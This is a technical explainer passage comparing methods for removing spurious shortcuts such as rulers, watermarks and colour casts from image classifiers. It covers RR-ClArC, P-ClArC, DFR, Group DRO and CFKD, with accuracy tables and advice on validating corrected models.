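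### Penalising sensitivity to the concept

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and trains the model to stop responding to the artifact. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_class + λ(∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

Here *f*(*a*) is the list of class scores, *m* contains a weight for each class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇ₐ measures how quickly the weighted score changes with each activation. Its dot product with *v* measures how quickly the score changes as the amount of the artifact increases.

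Suppose the score for melanoma is 2a₁ + a₂ and *m* selects only that score. The gradient is (2, 1), so with *v* = (1, 0) the sensitivity is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. If training lowers the weight on a₁ from 2 to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.25λ.

Some choices of the weights in *m* let the artifact's effects on different classes cancel out. If the artifact raises the melanoma score by 2 and lowers the benign score by 2, weights of (1, 1) give a total sensitivity of zero and no penalty, while weights of (1, −1) give a sensitivity of 4 and a penalty of 16λ. RR-ClArC can choose the signs at random, which its developers found to work better, perhaps because it prevents this cancellation.

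Right for the Right Reasons, an older method, applies a similar penalty to pixels. It requires a mask of the artifact and penalises the model when its output is sensitive to pixels inside the mask. This works for a timestamp or a band-aid, but a mask can't separate a scanner's colour cast from the rest of the image.

Anders and colleagues warn that penalties of this kind don't guarantee that the model uses its input correctly, because other researchers have shown that a model's heatmaps can change arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a model's score is flat when a₁ is near 1, as in clean images, and when it is near 3, as in images with the artifact, but rises by 5 in between. The penalty is zero for both kinds of image, although adding the artifact still raises the score by 5.

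### Using the group labels directly

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the real feature but gives it too little weight, so it retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of samples from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this set. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, that group has eight training images, which allows only 32 images in total. The networks had usually memorised these images already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed.

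On Follicles, the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, which left more room for improvement. DFR came second. Its developers recommend setting aside separate images for this step, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would have the same data. This probably made DFR look worse than it would if used as intended.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains on all the samples and minimises Σ w_g L_g, where L_g is the loss of group *g* and w_g is a weight that grows when that loss is high. An optional adjustment adds *C*/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and *C* is a constant. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.05 for a group of 392 training images and 0.35 for a group of eight.

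Weighting doesn't stop a network from memorising eight images, so Group DRO also relies on strong regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights. Researchers normally use Group DRO to train a model from the beginning, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already trained, where the loss was often minimal at the start.

### Training on edited images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates samples missing from the dataset, using edited images that an expert has judged. If the model switches to "benign" after an edit but the expert still sees a melanoma, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with the label "melanoma". If the expert agrees with the model, CFKD discards the image.

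This adds samples that conflict with the shortcut, even when the original data contain none. An earlier study found that CFKD could reduce a model's bias when the artifact correlated perfectly with the class. Group DRO and DFR can't handle this case because they need samples from every group, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that contains both samples with the artifact and samples without it.

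CFKD requires judgements of edited images instead of group labels. Delzer and Bender generated four edited images for each training and validation sample, so a dataset of 1,000 images needs 4,000 judgements. CFKD also involves training an image generator, and it used the most computation of the five methods they compared.

### How five methods compare

The table shows average group accuracy on the test data, in percent. DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods used the true group labels.

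| Dataset and version | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
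| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the best result on six of the nine dataset versions. Its average gain was about 19 percentage points, compared with 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for P-ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for DFR. It was also the only method that clearly helped on CelebA Blond, where the spurious feature is gender.

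On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, however, CFKD left the group average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edited tissue images looked plausible, and Delzer and Bender could not work out what had gone wrong, though a pathologist might have been able to.

There are two reasons to be cautious about CFKD's lead. First, the "expert" was a model trained on a version of the data with equal groups. Fatigue couldn't affect its judgments, and a developer with an unannotated artifact doesn't have such balanced data to train on. CFKD also used this model's judgments to decide when to stop training, while the other methods relied on a few validation images. Second, Bender was the first author of the work that introduced CFKD, and both researchers have since published on it together. They tuned the ClArC methods much more extensively than CFKD, which is evidence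 against simple favouritism, but an independent test with human experts would be more convincing.

Four of the methods become less attractive when the group labels come from SpRAy, the heatmap clustering method. The next table gives their average group accuracy on the five dataset versions where SpRAy produced usable labels. CFKD doesn't use group labels, so its results stay the same.

| Dataset and version | Before | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
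|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 76.1 |

RR-ClArC lost the most accuracy with poor labels, falling from 68.7% with true labels to 57.0% on CelebA Smiling, and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, where the corrected model was worse than the original. P-ClArC improved on the original model in every case, even with poor labels.

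The wrong labels are only a partial explanation. On Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, yet switching to them raised RR-ClArC's result by 7 points on the symmetric version and lowered P-ClArC's by 9 points on the asymmetric version. So differences this large can arise even when the labels hardly change.

### Tuning on two images per group

Much of this instability comes from how Delzer and Bender had to choose between versions of a corrected model. They picked the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set, where the smallest groups have two images each. One mistake in a group of two lowers the average by 12.5 points, compared with about 0.26 points in a group of 98, so a single conflicting image counts as much as 49 ordinary ones.

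Trying many settings makes a lucky result likely. Suppose a developer tests 100 settings, and every resulting model gets only 30% of conflicting samples right. The symmetric datasets have four conflicting images for validation. Each model has a 0.8% chance of getting all four right, so the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 56% if the results are independent. The developer would then choose a model that looks corrected but still relies on the shortcut.

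The experiments show the same problem. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 1, while test accuracy was highest with it after layer 6. On CelebA Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the RR-ClArC model with the twelfth-highest validation score did about as well on the test data as the best model with true labels, but its rank meant it wasn't selected. The concept vector was evidently good enough, and the failure came from choosing the wrong model.

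Follicles has larger groups, but with SpRAy's labels, validation accuracy still barely predicted test accuracy. Some validation labels were wrong, so selecting on validation accuracy favoured the wrong behaviour. When labelling time is limited, developers should therefore check the validation images by hand first. They can also limit the number of settings they try. Group DRO and DFR have few settings to tune, which probably helped make Group DRO's results more consistent.

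### Damage to valid features

A correction can weaken real evidence along with the artifact. Suppose the concept vector in the two-unit example is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), and the second activation measures how irregular a mole's border is. Projection then moves a clean image from (1, 3) to (0.04, 2.28). The irregular border had put the image's second activation 2 above the clean average, and projection removes 0.72 of that even though the image contains no ruler.

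Pahde and colleagues observed this collateral damage. They trained networks on data with inserted artifacts, corrected the networks, and tested them on clean images and on images with the artifact added to every class. The table shows accuracy on the skin photographs, where the artifact was a black circle. Each cell lists accuracy on clean images first, then on images with the circle.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
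|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.27 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.31 |
| P-ClArC | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.30 |

P-ClArC halved the VGG16's accuracy on clean images. Reactive P-ClArC avoids this by applying the projection only to samples that meet a condition, such as a high bias score. It restored clean accuracy to 0.84 and did as well as ordinary P-ClArC on images with the circle. But a melanoma photographed with a ruler would still lose any valid features that overlap with the ruler's direction, and the method would not correct an image if it failed to detect the ruler.

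Pahde and colleagues used P-ClArC without further training, so the network could not learn a better rule after losing the shortcut. Delzer and Bender continued training, which may be one reason P-ClArC improved average group accuracy on all nine of their dataset versions.

The results for the vision transformer are much weaker. The ClArC methods raised its accuracy on images with the circle by at most 0.04, while Right for the Right Reasons raised it from 0.27 to 0.59. Kuhn and colleagues also achieved their gains on a vision transformer by masking parts of the image. On this evidence, corrections that target image regions work better for transformers than those that target a single direction in the last layer. Artifacts that aren't confined to a region remain unsolved for transformers. On chest X-rays with extra brightness, the transformer's accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.32 at best, while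 RR-ClArC raised the ResNet50's from 0.44 to 0.79.

Right for the Right Reasons does not always need hand-drawn masks. For the VGG16, masks computed from the concept vector gave the same accuracy on images with the circle as the true masks, 0.73, even though the computed masks covered mainly the circle's border. But for the ResNet50, the computed masks gave an accuracy of only 0.43, while the true masks gave 0.51.

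Removing a concept can also do damage when the concept is valid for another class. P-ClArC removes a concept for all classes at once, so removing pacemakers to improve the diagnosis of an enlarged heart would also make it harder for the model to report implanted devices. RR-ClArC can set the weight in *m* to 1 for "enlarged heart" and 0 for "implanted device", which penalises the use of pacemakers only for the "enlarged heart" class. Delzer and Bender could not test this advantage, because their tasks have only two classes and the shortcut affects both.

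### When another shortcut takes over

Removing one shortcut doesn't ensure that the model learns the real task. Pahde and colleagues caution that unlearning an invalid strategy may do too little to encourage a valid one, especially when developers edit a model without further training.

The usual group accuracies can fail to reveal a replacement shortcut. Suppose developers remove a watermark's influence, and the model now relies on background colour, which agrees with the class in 90% of images. If background and watermark are unrelated within each class, the model will be 90% accurate in all four groups defined by class and watermark. Average and worst-group accuracy will then both be 90%, which suggests the removal fully succeeded, but the model will misclassify every image whose background conflicts with its class.

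The replacement can also be the same artifact represented differently inside the model, such as by a second set of units that detects rulers. Schnake and colleagues address this case by cleaning the input, so that no part of the model receives the removed elements. The model could still switch from rulers to band-aids, because band-aids would remain in the images.

### Checking the corrected model

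The first check is group accuracy, which requires enough conflicting samples that were not used in tuning. If a model gets 80% of 100 conflicting samples right, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 400 samples, it is about 4. Delzer and Bender had at least 400 test images per group for Squares, CelebA Smiling and Camelyon17, far more than most developers will have for an artifact they have just found.

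Developers should check accuracy for every group, because a correction can raise it for one group and lower it for another. On the symmetric version of CelebA Blond, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. On the asymmetric version of Squares, DFR with SpRAy's labels improved the original worst group so much that one of the large groups became the weakest.

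Inserting the artifact into clean images tests the model's response more directly. The ResNet50 lost 59 points when the black circle appeared, and still lost 10 after correction with RR-ClArC. Overall accuracy may not be sensitive enough for this test. In the heart recordings, adding static noise lowered the uncorrected model's accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, but raised the false positive rate for an enlarged left ventricle from 0 to 0.43. P-ClArC reduced that rate to 0.02, RR-ClArC to 0.09 and Right for the Right Reasons only to 0.32.

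Measures of the model's internal sensitivity are less reliable, and a developer who looks only at them can misjudge whether a correction worked. RR-ClArC reduced the vision transformer's measured sensitivity to the circle from 1.47 to 0.00, yet its accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. For the heart recordings, Pahde and colleagues measured how far the share of recordings with a positive response to the artifact was from 50%, so zero means no consistent reliance. P-ClArC raised this measure from 0.06 to 0.10 even though it almost eliminated the false positives.

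Neither group accuracy nor insertion can detect a shortcut that nobody has identified, so developers should also repeat the search on the corrected model. Further training may have changed how the model represents the data, so they need to compute new heatmaps and activations, and an old concept vector may no longer point towards the artifact. Adding a method they didn't use the first time may reveal something the first search missed. Any new cluster needs the same expert review and testing as before.

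Testing on data from a new source can expose shortcuts that all these checks miss, and it requires only class labels. The full Camelyon17 collection includes images from two hospitals that Delzer and Bender left out. Testing on those images would show whether a network corrected for one pair of colour casts also handles others. A low score could have other causes, such as sicker patients or a different microscope, and a high score proves little if the new hospital has the same artifacts. Running the original and corrected models on the same new images helps to separate these explanations, because the patients and equipment are the same for both.
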